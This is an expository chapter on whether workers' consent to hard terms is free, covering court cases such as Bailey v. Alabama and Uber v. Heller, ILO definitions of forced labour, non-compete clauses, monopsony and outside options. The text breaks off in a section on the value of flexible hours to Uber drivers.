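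Basu shows that acts that each harm nobody can add up to a serious harm. He shows this in a model with infinitely many workers, where one signature never makes a difference, and also for a small group of people who cannot notice very small changes. Most people cannot taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee, but they can taste a few hundred. In the same way, three workers might each sign without the others noticing a difference, and all three might then prefer that nobody had signed.

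If jobs lose only 1 in value, the signers gain and the refusers lose, so a ban helps some workers and harms others. Basu (2003), in *The Economics and Law of Sexual Harassment in the Workplace*, starts from the same kind of firm and builds a case for legislation. His case includes the moral premise that nobody should be worse off for not wanting to be harassed. It seems fair that people who prefer to sleep all day earn less, but not that a woman earns less because she objects to harassment.

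Basu needs a premise like this because almost any popular choice affects other people's terms. If many parents want evening shifts, pay for those shifts may fall, but few people would ban parents from taking them. Whether a worker should ever have to accept lower pay to avoid serious physical danger is more debatable.

On this argument, a ban on hazardous work is meant to protect workers who would refuse it, not those who accept it. If a worker willingly risks her health for more money, Basu thinks others have no business stopping her for her own good. He suggests the same defence for the 1932 American law against "yellow-dog" contracts, in which workers promised not to join a union. If many firms demanded this promise, workers who wanted to keep the right to join might find only much worse jobs.

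Basu's slightly different argument for limiting hours is that people may accept fourteen-hour days because hourly pay is low, and that so many people working these hours may keep pay low. A legal limit could reduce the supply of labour and raise hourly pay until hardly anyone wanted to work such long days.

Basu's models show that these things can happen, but not how often. He accepts that someone would have to show that the argument applies to a particular market. If it does not apply to workers who give up union rights for jobs in export zones, he thinks governments should allow those contracts.

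### Epstein and extra pay for danger

The American legal scholar Richard Epstein would let workers and employers set far more of the terms themselves. In a 1984 defence of contracts that either side can end at any time, he argues that they usually know their own interests better than lawmakers do. He accepts limits for fraud, duress and harm to outsiders. But he doubts that unequal bargaining power justifies compulsory terms, because even a rich employer has to offer more than its rivals do to hire workers.

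The theory of compensating pay supports Epstein's position. Shaw relied on it when he presumed that Farwell's wages reflected the dangers of the railway. Suppose that safe racks would cost a hatchet factory 2 a day for each painter, and that a painter would accept unsafe ones for an extra 1 a day. If the factory keeps the unsafe racks and pays her an extra 1.50, each is better off by 0.50 a day. A law requiring safe racks would take that gain away. If she wanted an extra 3 instead, the factory would save money by buying the safe racks, and no law would be needed.

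This works only if the painter understands the danger. If she asks for 1 in extra pay because she underestimates the risk, but would ask for 3 if she understood it, the factory will keep the unsafe racks even though safe ones are worth more to her than they cost. She also needs other employers to turn to, and the harm must not fall on anyone else. Even then, extra pay does not always appear. Folke and Rickne (2022), in *Sexual Harassment and Gender Inequality in the Labor Market*, found that within workplaces a higher risk of harassment went with lower wages.

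The theory is also a better defence of risks that workers accept when they are hired than of risks that employers add later. An applicant can compare a dangerous job with a safe one before she accepts either, but Lamson had been at the factory for years when the new racks arrived. If leaving would have made him worse off by the equivalent of 4 a day, the company could have introduced a danger as bad for him as losing 3 a day without raising his pay, and he would still have stayed.

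It also fits safety rules better than the minimum wage, because a firm cannot compensate a worker for low pay by paying her more, though it can offer her something else. Suppose a courier values choosing her own hours at 3 an hour, but her work is then worth only 11 an hour to the firm. She would prefer 10 an hour with flexible hours to 12 with fixed ones, and the firm would gain as well. A minimum wage of 12 prevents this deal, so Epstein has a real objection. But if the law let her waive the minimum, the firm could demand the same waiver from couriers who have no use for flexible hours and no better job to go to.

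## How does the law treat the right to quit and the lack of alternatives?

A court that will enforce a contract for low pay or long hours will usually still refuse to make the worker stay. In 1905 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down New York's limit on bakers' hours, but in 1911 it ruled that Alabama could not punish a farmhand for quitting. Charles Evans Hughes wrote the 1911 opinion and, as Chief Justice, the 1937 opinion upholding the minimum wage that Elsie Parrish had sued to collect.

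### A farmhand and a $15 advance

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) concerned Alonzo Bailey, a Black farmhand who agreed to work for the Riverside Company for a year at $12 a month. The company advanced him $15 and was to deduct $1.25 from his pay each month, so repaying the debt would take the full year. Bailey left after a little over a month and did not repay the money.

Alabama made it a crime to take an advance with intent to defraud an employer. Prosecutors had found this intent hard to prove, so in 1903 the state allowed juries to infer it merely because a worker had left without just cause and still owed the money. Alabama's courts also barred defendants from testifying about their unspoken intentions. A jury convicted Bailey on the evidence of the company's manager alone, and the judge fined him $30 plus costs, with 136 days of hard labour if he could not pay.

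The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude, and an 1867 federal law bans peonage, which means compulsory work to pay off a debt. The Court held that Alabama's law violated both because its natural effect was to punish people for quitting. Bailey's agreement to work off the advance made no difference. Otherwise, an employer could put anyone into servitude by lending him a little money first. The company could still sue Bailey for its loss.

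A worker's agreement can therefore make him liable for money, but it cannot oblige him to keep working. His right to stop is non-waivable.

Holmes dissented. He argued that the threat of a lawsuit for damages also pushes people to keep their promises, and that a fine or prison sentence only pushes harder. He saw no reason why the state should not help enforce a fair labour contract, and thought it should prohibit an unfair one. He also thought workers would get worse terms if employers could do nothing when workers broke their word.

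That last point has some force, since few employers will lend money to a worker who can walk away with it. But a man who owes $15 in damages can leave, find better pay and settle the debt later, whereas a man in prison cannot take the better job. Holmes's position is also hard to reconcile with his earlier ruling against Lamson, the hatchet painter, because staying in a job is no evidence that a worker accepts its dangers if he would go to prison for leaving.

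### Why quitting matters to those who stay

Florida kept a similar law for decades, re-enacting it even after courts had ruled against such laws. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), a U.S. Supreme Court case, an illiterate Black labourer had taken a $5 advance and failed to work it off. He pleaded guilty without a lawyer, and the judge sentenced him to a $100 fine or, if he could not pay, 60 days in jail. Florida argued that the presumption of fraud had played no part in the case, because Pollock had pleaded guilty. The Court answered that the presumption had probably led him to do so, and it struck down the whole law.

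The Court also said that a worker's defence against bad pay, hours or treatment is generally the right to change employers. If the employer can compel him to stay, there is "no power below to redress and no incentive above to relieve" bad conditions. Other workers suffer too, because they compete with people who cannot leave.

The Court cited the example of Maine's lumber camps, described in a 1910 federal report. Agents in Boston told recruits that the camps were a few miles from a town, but some men then had to walk 60 or 70 miles into the forest. When men began to leave in large numbers, the lumber companies got the state to pass a law against quitting before working off an advance. The law contained no presumption of fraud, but local judges convicted men as if it did. Foremen kept the rest at work by threatening them with jail, no matter how badly the agents had misled them.

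This reasoning helps explain why the law often protects the right to quit even where it doesn't regulate the terms of the job. A judge can enforce that right without knowing what a fair wage is. The worker can compare the job with others, change her mind as she learns more about it, and pressure her employer without going to court. But the right gives her little bargaining power if she has no other job to go to.

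### What counts as forced labour

The ILO's *Eradication of forced labour* (2007) explains the two-part definition of forced labour in the ILO's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 (Convention 29). Someone must exact the work "under the menace of any penalty", and the worker must not have "offered himself voluntarily".

The penalty can be criminal or the loss of a privilege, for instance where promotion, housing or a university place depends on a worker's official record. The ILO's *A Global Alliance Against Forced Labour* (2005) adds threats to report migrants to the police, confiscate their identity papers or withhold their wages. The two parts of the definition overlap when a worker agrees only because of a threat. But many victims take the job willingly, often because a recruiter has lied to them, and find out later that they cannot leave. The ILO therefore also considers whether workers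 can withdraw their consent.

Working out of poverty alone does not meet the definition of forced labour. The 2005 report excludes "pure economic necessity", as when a worker feels unable to leave because she sees no other job. Better Work's *Forced Labour* (2013), guidance from a programme that monitors garment factories, takes the same view, but adds that a little coercion may be enough to make a vulnerable worker work against her will.

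Poverty can be hard to separate from penalties because the ILO counts dismissal as a possible penalty. Suppose a factory tells a seamstress to work late or lose her job. The fewer other jobs there are, the more frightening the threat is. The 2005 report treats such threats as penalties when the overtime exceeds her contract or the legal limit. Her poverty explains why the threat works, but the ILO objects because the factory has no right to demand the extra work. This reasoning is close to the moral baseline that philosophers use to separate threats from offers.

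### The building workers of Delhi

The Supreme Court of India gave economic need a much larger role in *People's Union for Democratic Rights v. Union of India* (1982). Contractors were building stadiums, flyovers and hotels in Delhi for the Asian Games. The minimum wage was 9.25 rupees a day, but recruiters kept one rupee as commission, so the workers received 8.25.

India's constitution bans forced labour, including by private employers. The country's Supreme Court held that force can be physical or legal, but can also come from hunger and poverty. It reasoned that a starving man with no other work will take whatever an employer offers, so he does not act "as a free agent with a choice between alternatives".

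Taken literally, this could make most work by very poor people forced labour. The Court avoided that result by treating work as forced only when it paid less than the minimum wage. It presumed that nobody would willingly work for less than he was legally owed, so anyone who did must be acting under compulsion.

This is an odd way to measure freedom, because a hungry labourer has no more alternatives at 9.25 rupees than at 8.25, and he may never have heard of the minimum wage. If the government raised the minimum to 10, a job at 9.25 would become forced labour although nothing about the worker had changed. The rule makes better sense as a way to enforce the minimum wage. The petitioners could bring their case directly to the Supreme Court only if it involved a fundamental right, and the ban on forced labour is one. The remedy also fits this reading, since the Court ordered the contractors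 to pay the full minimum wage directly to the workers and did not cancel their jobs.

A year later, the Supreme Court of India followed this decision and held that people building a road as famine relief were entitled to the minimum wage of 7 rupees a day, even though a state law had allowed lower pay for such work.

### The strawberry pickers of Manolada

*Chowdury and Others v. Greece*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2017, concerned 42 Bangladeshi migrants without work permits who had picked strawberries near the village of Manolada. Their employers promised 22 euros for seven hours' work and 3 euros for each extra hour, minus 3 euros a day for food. The men worked from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. under armed guards and lived in shacks without toilets or running water. The employers did not pay them, and warned that they would be paid only if they kept working. In April 2013, when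 a crowd of workers went to demand their wages, a guard opened fire and seriously injured 30 people.

A Greek court convicted a guard and one of the employers of causing grievous bodily harm, but acquitted all the defendants of human trafficking. It reasoned that the workers had known and accepted the terms, could go shopping and play cricket in their free time, and were free to look for other jobs.

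The European Court disagreed. It held that workers do not offer themselves for work voluntarily when an employer abuses its power or takes advantage of their vulnerability to exploit them. Their earlier consent is relevant but not decisive. Even if these men had first agreed freely, the situation changed when the employers withheld their pay. If they left, they risked arrest and deportation and would probably never receive the money they were owed.

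Withheld pay makes leaving more expensive every day. If all twelve hours counted as work, each man earned 34 euros a day after the charge for food. He would lose 340 euros by leaving after ten days and 2,040 by leaving after sixty. The Greek court took the men's staying as evidence of their freedom, but a man who had been cheated for longer had more reason to stay.

The ruling does not make every hard bargain with a poor person forced labour. The Court repeated that work under a freely negotiated contract is not forced labour merely because the worker faces sanctions for breaking the contract. The pickers' case involved unpaid wages, the risk of deportation and armed guards as well as poverty. But the phrase about taking advantage of vulnerability is broad, and a later court could apply it to an employer that pays on time but very little.

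Suppose a destitute man takes a building job because he would otherwise go hungry. If the job pays the minimum wage and he can quit without a penalty, none of the three approaches would normally treat it as forced labour. If it pays even one rupee less, India's Supreme Court would call it forced labour, but the ILO would still require a penalty. The European Court would examine how the employer had used his weakness.

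### Non-compete clauses

Many contracts make leaving costly without forbidding it. A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining or starting a rival business, usually for a fixed period after she leaves. Suppose a rival delivery firm would pay the courier 14 an hour, while the best job outside deliveries pays 10. With a non-compete, she is still free to quit, but her best alternative pays 10 instead of 14, so her firm can keep her by paying 11.

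Courts in England and most American states enforce non-compete clauses if they are reasonable in length and scope and protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets. Some states, including California, North Dakota, Oklahoma and Minnesota, enforce almost none of them against employees, and several others don't enforce them against workers below a certain income. Florida, by contrast, has since 2025 allowed non-competes of up to four years for some highly paid workers.

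The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, adopted a nationwide ban on non-competes in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas set it aside before it took effect. The Commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 and turned to individual cases, starting with one against a pet-cremation company that had imposed non-competes on almost all its staff. As of late 2026, the law therefore still varies mainly by state.

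The economists Evan Starr, J. J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed more than 11,000 American workers in 2014 and estimated that 18% then had a non-compete clause. Only about a tenth of those who signed one negotiated over it, and roughly a third first saw it after accepting the job. Workers who learned of the clause before accepting earned about 10% more than similar workers without one, and received more training. Those who learned of it afterwards had no such advantage. This fits the theory that workers can bargain for compensation when they know what they are giving up, although firms that disclose the clause early may also be better employers in general.

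Changes in the law give stronger evidence because they affect workers who did not choose whether to have a non-compete. Oregon restricted non-competes for hourly workers in 2008. Michael Lipsitz and Starr found that this raised hourly wages by 2–3% on average and made workers more likely to change jobs. That average includes the many workers who never had a non-compete, so the gain for those who did was probably larger. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, and Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that mobility rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

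These results are evidence against the claim that employers generally pay workers enough to make up for a non-compete. If they did, a ban should have lowered wages, because employers would no longer have to pay for the restriction. A non-compete may still encourage a firm to train its staff or share secrets with them, but this is a weak reason to impose one on a sandwich maker.

Courts' refusal to enforce non-competes is not enough to protect workers. Starr, Prescott and Bishara also found that the clauses discouraged workers from leaving even in states where they were void, apparently because many workers believed they were binding.

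### Training debts and tied visas

Some employers require workers to repay the cost of their training if they leave early. This can be reasonable when the training is useful in any job, because a firm may not spend 1,200 on a course for someone who could leave the next day. A debt that falls by 100 a month for a year would protect the firm without keeping the worker there for long. Repayment is much harder to justify if the firm charges 5,000 for a week of instruction in its own procedures.

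European Union law bars employers from charging workers for training that the law or a collective agreement requires the employer to provide. California bans most contracts signed from 2026 onwards that make workers pay for leaving, with exceptions for some signing bonuses and transferable qualifications.

A large enough fee for quitting can also amount to forced labour. In 2019, a federal judge in New York ruled against a group of nursing-home companies that had recruited nurses from the Philippines and required them to pay up to $25,000 if they left early. The judge held that the fee was an unenforceable penalty, and that the companies had used it to keep the nurses at work in violation of the federal law against trafficking and forced labour. The Supreme Court said in *Bailey* that an employer may recover its loss when a worker quits, but these fees exceeded that loss, and a nurse who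 could not pay them might have felt almost as trapped as Bailey.

When a visa is tied to a job, the government makes it harder to quit. A worker on Britain's Skilled Worker visa who loses or leaves her job usually has about 60 days to find another approved sponsor or leave the country. American H-1B visas, mostly for graduates, have a similar grace period. A worker may put up with unpaid overtime because losing her job could force her to leave the country, even if her employer never mentions her visa.

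In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court held that the government's policy of tying foreign workers' permits to a single employer violated their dignity and liberty. The lead opinion compared the policy to a modern form of slavery. A defender of tied visas could reply that nobody has to come, and that a migrant is better off with a tied visa than with none. But even if a state has no duty to admit a worker, it does not follow that it may admit her on terms that take away her main defence against a bad employer. Governments can limit the damage by tying visas to an industry or by letting mistreated workers change employers quickly.

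### Uber and a driver from Toronto

A court may also set aside all or part of a contract when a weaker party has agreed to very unfair terms. This doctrine, called unconscionability, can apply even if the worker remains free to leave.

The leading recent example is *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2020. David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app and earned about 400 to 600 Canadian dollars for a week of 40 to 50 hours. He started a class action, arguing that drivers were employees with a right to the minimum wage and other protections under Ontario law. But to use the app, he had clicked to accept a standard contract that required disputes to go to mediation and then arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting that process would cost him US$14,500 in fees, plus any travel and legal costs.

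The majority held that unconscionability has two elements:

- **Unequal bargaining power:** one party cannot adequately protect its own interests when making the contract, for example because it is desperate or cannot understand the terms.
- **An improvident bargain:** the terms unduly benefit the stronger party or unduly harm the weaker one, judged when they make the contract.

Heller could not negotiate the contract, which included no information about the arbitration fees. The fees were close to what he earned in a year, so he could not realistically bring any claim. The majority held that the arbitration clause was invalid, so Heller could continue his case in Ontario.

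Both elements are necessary. A poor driver who accepts a fair contract has no claim, and neither does a rich company that knowingly makes a foolish deal. The doctrine is therefore consistent with the case of the surgeon's patient, whose consent to the operation can be valid even if a court refuses to enforce the fee.

The majority also decided that the weaker party does not have to show that the stronger one knowingly took advantage of him. This matters for standard contracts, because a company may know nothing about the person who clicks "accept". English courts are usually stricter and look for morally blameworthy conduct by the stronger party.

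Justice Russell Brown agreed that Heller should win, but thought the majority had made the doctrine too vague. Almost every consumer and worker accepts standard terms without bargaining, so businesses might not know which of their contracts courts would enforce. Brown would have struck down the arbitration clause because it blocked access to justice. Justice Suzanne Côté, who dissented, would have sent the case to arbitration, provided Uber advanced the fees. Brown's approach is simpler for an arbitration clause, but it would not help a worker whose complaint was about pay. The majority's test could in principle apply to very low pay, but a judge would then have to decide what level of pay is too low.

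The Court responded to Heller's weak position by removing one clause from his agreement with Uber rather than cancelling all of it, and it left open whether he was an employee. The workers in Delhi likewise kept their jobs and received a higher wage, and Bailey still owed his employer $15. Courts seldom treat a lack of alternatives as proof that a worker never consented, and workers often benefit from this. If poverty alone made a contract void, a poor worker could not rely on the contract to claim her wages. A court or legislature can instead regulate the terms, so that she keeps the job without the ones she was too weak to refuse.

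## How free are workers to leave in practice?

The U.S. Supreme Court described the right to change employers as a worker's general defence against bad pay and treatment. That right is of little use to her unless another employer offers something better, she knows about the offer, and she can afford to move.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. A warehouse worker uses exit when she takes a job elsewhere, and voice when she complains to her manager or joins a union. Hirschman later explained that in his 1970 book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he had assumed that exit generally involves no sacrifice unless people feel loyal, while voice takes time and effort. This assumption fits a shopper changing toothpaste brands better than a worker quitting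 her job. The worker may go weeks without an income and, in the United States, usually cannot claim unemployment benefits if she quits without good cause.

The political theorist Robert Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, thinks exit is usually the better protection against domination, meaning subjection to power that nothing effectively checks. His example is the Anaconda Copper Mining Company, which dominated the labour market of Butte, Montana. Workers with nowhere else to go have to put up with low pay and abusive foremen. If many employers compete and workers can switch between them without loss, an abusive foreman loses his workers, so the owners have a reason to restrain him. The workers may never have to leave, because a believable threat to leave can be enough.

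Taylor does not think markets become like this without help. He wants governments to publish information about vacancies, help pay for moves to other regions, and break up agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff. He also favours capital grants and perhaps a basic income. But he would let employers dismiss workers without giving a reason, and he is wary of unions, works councils and detailed regulation because they give power to officials and representatives, who may abuse it in turn.

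The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives voice a much larger role. Her book *Private Government* (2017) compares the American workplace to a dictatorship whose subjects may leave, but only for another dictatorship. According to Cetty's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*, Anderson would make exit easier and give workers firmer legal rights, but prefers arrangements like Germany's, in which workers share in running the firm. Easier exit and legal rights may stop an employer from tyrannising its workers, but they do not make the employer accountable to them.

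Taylor replies with the example of a customer who lets a sushi chef choose her meal. The chef has power over what she eats, but he doesn't dominate her as long as she expects to enjoy it and could eat somewhere else. Taylor argues that a worker can likewise accept a manager's orders without being dominated if she has plenty of other jobs to choose from. The comparison fits someone choosing a first job better than someone ten years into one. A bad job can last much longer than a bad meal, and a long-serving worker may have bought a house nearby, which makes it harder to leave.

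Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, argues that even workers with reasonable alternatives are dominated if they depend on other people's cooperation or permission to produce anything at all. Taylor's capital grants partly address this, since workers could pool them to start a firm. But Bryan thinks people who own some productive property can still be dependent in this way, so a small grant might not free them.

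Exit can also weaken workers' voice, because those with the best prospects tend to leave first, and they may have been the most willing to complain. Taylor accepts this point, which he takes from Hirschman. As leaving gets easier, the workers who remain may at first become less safe, and become safer only once they can leave too. He therefore warns against adopting only some of his policies. For example, attacking unions without also stopping collusion between employers could leave workers more exposed than before.

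He also accepts giving workers a say as a second-best remedy where governments cannot make leaving a real option, as with farmworkers in California who are in the country illegally and fear deportation. Anderson would want workers to have a say even in a perfectly competitive market. But much of the disagreement is about how many workers are in a position like the farmworkers', which economists can partly measure.

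### How an employer's power lowers pay

Monopsony is an employer's power to pay workers less than their work is worth because they do not readily leave. The word originally meant a market with a single buyer, like Butte, but an employer with many rivals can have a lesser degree of this power.

Its effect on pay depends on the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, *e*, which measures how strongly the supply of workers to one firm responds to the pay it offers. If *e* is 2, raising pay by 1% increases the firm's supply of workers by 2%, and cutting pay by 1% reduces it by 2%.

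Suppose a delivery firm has 100 couriers, all on the same hourly wage *w*, and is thinking about hiring one more.

1. One more courier is an increase of 1%. If *e* is 2, the firm must raise pay by 0.5% to attract her.
2. The other 100 couriers get the same raise. Together, their raises cost 100 × 0.5% of *w*, which is half of *w*. For any value of *e*, they cost *w*/*e*.
3. The new courier therefore costs the firm her own wage plus these raises, or *w* + *w*/*e*.
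4. The firm gains by hiring as long as another courier's work is worth more than this. It stops when the two are equal.

If *v* is the value of the last courier's work, then *v* = *w* + *w*/*e*. Solving for the wage gives:

*w* = *v* × *e*/(1 + *e*)

When her work is worth 20 an hour and *e* is 2, the wage is 20 × 2/3, or about 13.3. At that wage, the last courier costs the firm 13.3 in pay and about 6.7 in raises for the others, which adds up to 20.

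| *e* | Hourly pay when the work is worth 20 | Pay as a share of the work's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 13.3 | 67% |
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 10 | 18.2 | 91% |

As *e* gets very large, pay approaches 20, as in Taylor's ideal market, because a firm that offers slightly less than its rivals loses all its workers. Pigou and Robinson called the difference between 20 and the wage "exploitation". A courier wage of 11 fits the formula when *e* is about 1.2.

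The formula assumes that the firm sets the wage itself, at the level that brings the most profit. A union or a minimum wage could change the result. The formula also assumes that the firm pays all its couriers the same. If the firm could find out the lowest pay each courier would accept and offer exactly that, it could hire another without giving anyone a raise. It would hire more couriers, but many of them would earn less than 13.3. Taylor thought employers rarely know enough about their workers to do this.

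### Measuring how readily workers leave

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where companies and researchers post small online tasks that pay a fixed reward. In the mid-2010s, switching employers there looked easy because many employers, called requesters, posted tasks on the same site.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated *e* there in two ways. For the first, they used records of more than 600,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 to check whether workers took better-paid batches sooner. A high reward may mean that a task is long or dull, so they used machine learning to adjust for each task's description, time limit and other features. After this adjustment, a 10% higher reward shortened the time a batch stayed on the site by only about 0.8%.

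They also reanalysed five experiments that varied pay at random. In three, workers browsing the site saw different rewards for the same task, and *e* was between 0.05 and 0.11. In the other two, researchers offered different bonuses for doing more to people who had already accepted a task, and *e* was between 0.1 and 0.5. Both methods gave an *e* of roughly 0.1, which means a requester that cut its reward by 10% would have lost only about 1% of its workers.

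If *e* is 0.1, the formula implies that workers earned about 9% of what their work was worth. This figure is hard to take literally, because a university researcher who pays 50 cents for a survey may have picked a round number without calculating the most profitable rate. Dube and colleagues also use a more complicated model, in which pay depends separately on how easily a requester attracts workers and how easily it keeps them. But their results are strong evidence that workers can be slow to leave even when leaving takes only a few clicks.

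They suggest two possible reasons. Workers may prefer particular kinds of task, or may find it too much trouble to work out which of the many tasks on offer is best. A worker who stays with a badly paid task because she enjoys it gets something in return for the lower pay, but one who stays because comparing tasks takes too long may just be losing money.

In more ordinary jobs, workers seem to respond more to pay. Ihsaan Bassier, Arindrajit Dube and Suresh Naidu (2022) used records of workers in Oregon who changed employers and estimated *e* at around 4. A worker whose labour is worth 20 would then earn 16 by the formula.

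This is still some way from Taylor's ideal. He recognises that milder forms of monopsony are more common than the extreme kind, and mentions hospitals that hire nurses. But he treats voice as an exception for markets where competition is hard to establish. If most employers have some monopsony power, that exception may cover a large share of jobs. Taylor could answer that governments should work harder to make *e* larger. But until they succeed, by his own argument, workers have a reason to want voice.

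### Why some workers have fewer options

In a perfectly competitive market, a worker who leaves can always find another job just as good. In practice, the next best job may be an hour away or need skills she doesn't have.

Caldwell and Danieli (2024), in *Outside Options in the Labour Market*, used German data to develop a way to estimate workers' options for other jobs from where similar workers end up. A woman probably has many options if people with her training and circumstances work in many kinds of job in many places, and few if nearly all of them do one kind of job in one town.

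Caldwell and Danieli found that differences in job options explain 20% of the gap between men's and women's earnings in Germany, and that most of the difference in options came from the costs of commuting and moving. Suppose two equally good bookkeepers live on the same street, but one has to collect a child from nursery at five. She can consider only the three firms nearby, while the other can consider thirty. A local firm can then pay her less for work of the same value.

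The 20% figure depends on the method. An early version of this research, in *Essays on imperfect competition in the labor market*, put the figure at about a third. It estimated how much pay rises when workers' other options improve, using the arrival of high-speed trains among other changes.

Distance matters for low-paid workers too. Datta (2022), in *Local Monopsony Power*, studied a low-paying British firm with hundreds of sites. He emphasises that workers dislike commuting, so jobs in different places are poor substitutes for one another, and an employer can have more power over pay in some places than in others.

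Counting the local employers in a worker's occupation can also misrepresent her options. In *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2021) used the résumés of 16 million American workers to show that people often change occupation, though how often varies widely by occupation. A cashier might be able to move into office work if the local supermarket cuts her pay, while a worker with a very specialised licence may have to move to another city to find another employer.

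### What workers believe about pay elsewhere

Even a worker with good options may not know she has them. Simon Jäger, Christopher Roth, Nina Roussille and Benjamin Schoefer (2024) tested this in *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options*. They asked workers in Germany what they would expect to earn if they had to find another job, and compared the answers with estimates of what these workers would actually earn.

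The workers assumed that pay elsewhere was close to their own. Those whose pay would change by 10% if they moved expected it to change by only about 1%. People at low-paying firms therefore tended to underestimate what they could earn elsewhere.

Suppose our courier earns 11 an hour and could earn 14 at another firm. If she makes the same mistake, she expects to gain about 0.30 an hour by moving, instead of 3. If the trouble of changing jobs is as bad for her as losing 1 an hour, she will stay even if her employer does nothing to keep her, though leaving would make her better off by the equivalent of 2 an hour.

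Jäger, Roth, Roussille and Schoefer also told some of the workers what similar people earned. These workers corrected their beliefs and changed their plans for job search and pay negotiations. This part of the study covers only plans, so it does not show how many of them would have moved. In the economists' model, such mistaken beliefs keep pessimistic workers in low-paid jobs and let their employers go on paying less.

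In *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, Caldwell and Harmon studied how workers in Denmark hear about better jobs. People often learn of openings from former coworkers, so they tracked what happened to workers when their former coworkers' new employers wanted more staff. The workers became more likely to change jobs, and their pay rose. Their skills had not suddenly improved, so they had probably heard about better options.

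### Do employers pay extra for bad conditions?

A defender of a hard job may say that its pay already makes up for its hardships. Economists call extra pay for bad conditions a compensating differential, and the theory behind it supports Epstein's position. If the theory is right, the difference in pay between a pleasant job and an unpleasant one that needs the same skills shows how much the conditions bother a worker who is only just willing to take the unpleasant job.

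The extra pay that workers get for danger is hard to measure in practice. Suppose a skilled worker could earn 30 in a dangerous job or 27 in a safe one, while an unskilled worker could earn 15 in a dangerous job or 13 in a safe one. The skilled worker can afford to give up the extra 3 and takes the safe job, but the unskilled worker needs the extra 2 and takes the dangerous one. An economist who compares their wages finds 27 for the safe job and 15 for the dangerous one, so danger appears to lower pay, although each worker would earn more in a dangerous job than in a safe one.

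Researchers try to compare workers with the same skills, but cannot see everything an employer sees. Workers also differ in what they mind. If enough people like working at night, a bakery can fill its night shift without paying extra, even if most people would hate working then.

The economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais avoided some of these problems with an experiment, described in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017). They asked applicants to an American call centre to choose between two versions of the job, one with ordinary office hours and one with a different schedule or the option to work from home. They varied the difference in pay at random to see how much money it took to change people's choices.

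On average, applicants would give up 20% of their pay to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice, and 8% to work from home. Most would not accept lower pay to choose their own hours, although a minority valued that choice highly.

By these figures, an average applicant would be about equally happy with a job paying 12 an hour on a regular schedule and one paying 15 an hour on a schedule that the employer keeps changing. If the second job pays only 13, she is worse off in it even though it pays more. Still, the experiment measured what applicants wanted, not what employers generally pay. An employer that needs only a few workers can hire the ones who mind schedule changes least, at a smaller premium than the average applicant would want.

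In *Home Sweet Home*, Zoë Cullen, Bobak Pakzad-Hurson and Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2025) studied real job choices by American tech workers and found that, on average, they would accept 25% less pay for a job that was partly or fully remote. The theory that pay compensates for worse conditions predicts that office jobs should pay more than similar remote ones, but the economists found no such difference. Tech workers are better placed in the labour market than most, so it would be unwise to assume that cleaners or meat packers get full compensation for bad conditions.

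### Does staying show that a worker is content?

When workers have not quit a hard job, as its defenders often point out, they probably think leaving would be worse for them. They could be wrong, like the German workers who underestimated pay elsewhere. They could also be right and still be miserable, if they cannot commute any further, the other jobs nearby are just as bad, or a non-compete clause prevents them from taking a better one.

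Cetty argues that workers who do not quit are not necessarily satisfied, and that many of Anderson's critics assume full employment. When there are plenty of vacancies, a worker who dislikes her boss can look for another job with some confidence, so if she stays, it may be because she prefers to. When vacancies are scarce, she may keep a job she hates because she is afraid of having none.

Low turnover can even be a sign that workers are in a strong position. If Taylor is right that a believable threat to leave is often enough to secure good treatment, few workers with good options will need to quit. When nobody quits a firm, it may be because the firm is a very good employer or because there are no other employers nearby.

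One way to tell whether workers stay by choice or because they have nowhere else to go is to see what happens when the job gets worse. If a firm cuts pay by 10% and a third of its staff leave within a few months, those workers had somewhere else to go, and they had probably been staying because the old terms suited them. If almost nobody leaves, the workers may be trapped, or they may like the work enough to do it for less. The firm's records can't show which, so someone has to ask the workers, preferably without their manager present.

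## Does choosing gig work show that its terms are fair?

Many gig workers tell researchers they like the job. Lindsey Cameron, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought gig work was terrible and exploitative when she began studying ride-hailing. She interviewed 63 drivers over five years, and many "really liked it", she told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal.

People choose gig work for understandable reasons. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms accept almost anyone with a suitable vehicle, whatever their other commitments, and workers choose their own hours. Schor, Attwood-Charles and colleagues (2020) cite figures in *Dependence and precarity in the platform economy* showing that about half of Uber's drivers worked 15 hours a week or less, and only 7% worked more than 50. They interviewed 112 people, mostly around Boston, who earned money through seven platforms.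 One of them, Tamara, delivered meals with her baby asleep in the car, which few ordinary employers would allow. Lenny, a student, did odd jobs through TaskRabbit instead of a catering job where managers treated workers badly.

### What flexibility was worth to Uber drivers

Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) used Uber's records in *The Value of Flexible Work* to estimate how much drivers gain from choosing their hours. They estimated how drivers' reservation wages (the lowest pay they would accept) change from hour to hour. If a driver who usually works on Tuesday evenings stays at home one Tuesday when the pay is as good as usual, her reservation wage is probably higher that evening, perhaps because her child is ill.

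Suppose that driving pays 20 an hour and a driver could work for one hour each evening.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her reservation wage | 8 | 12 | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| Her gain from driving at pay of 20 | 12 | 8 | −10 | 10 | −5 |

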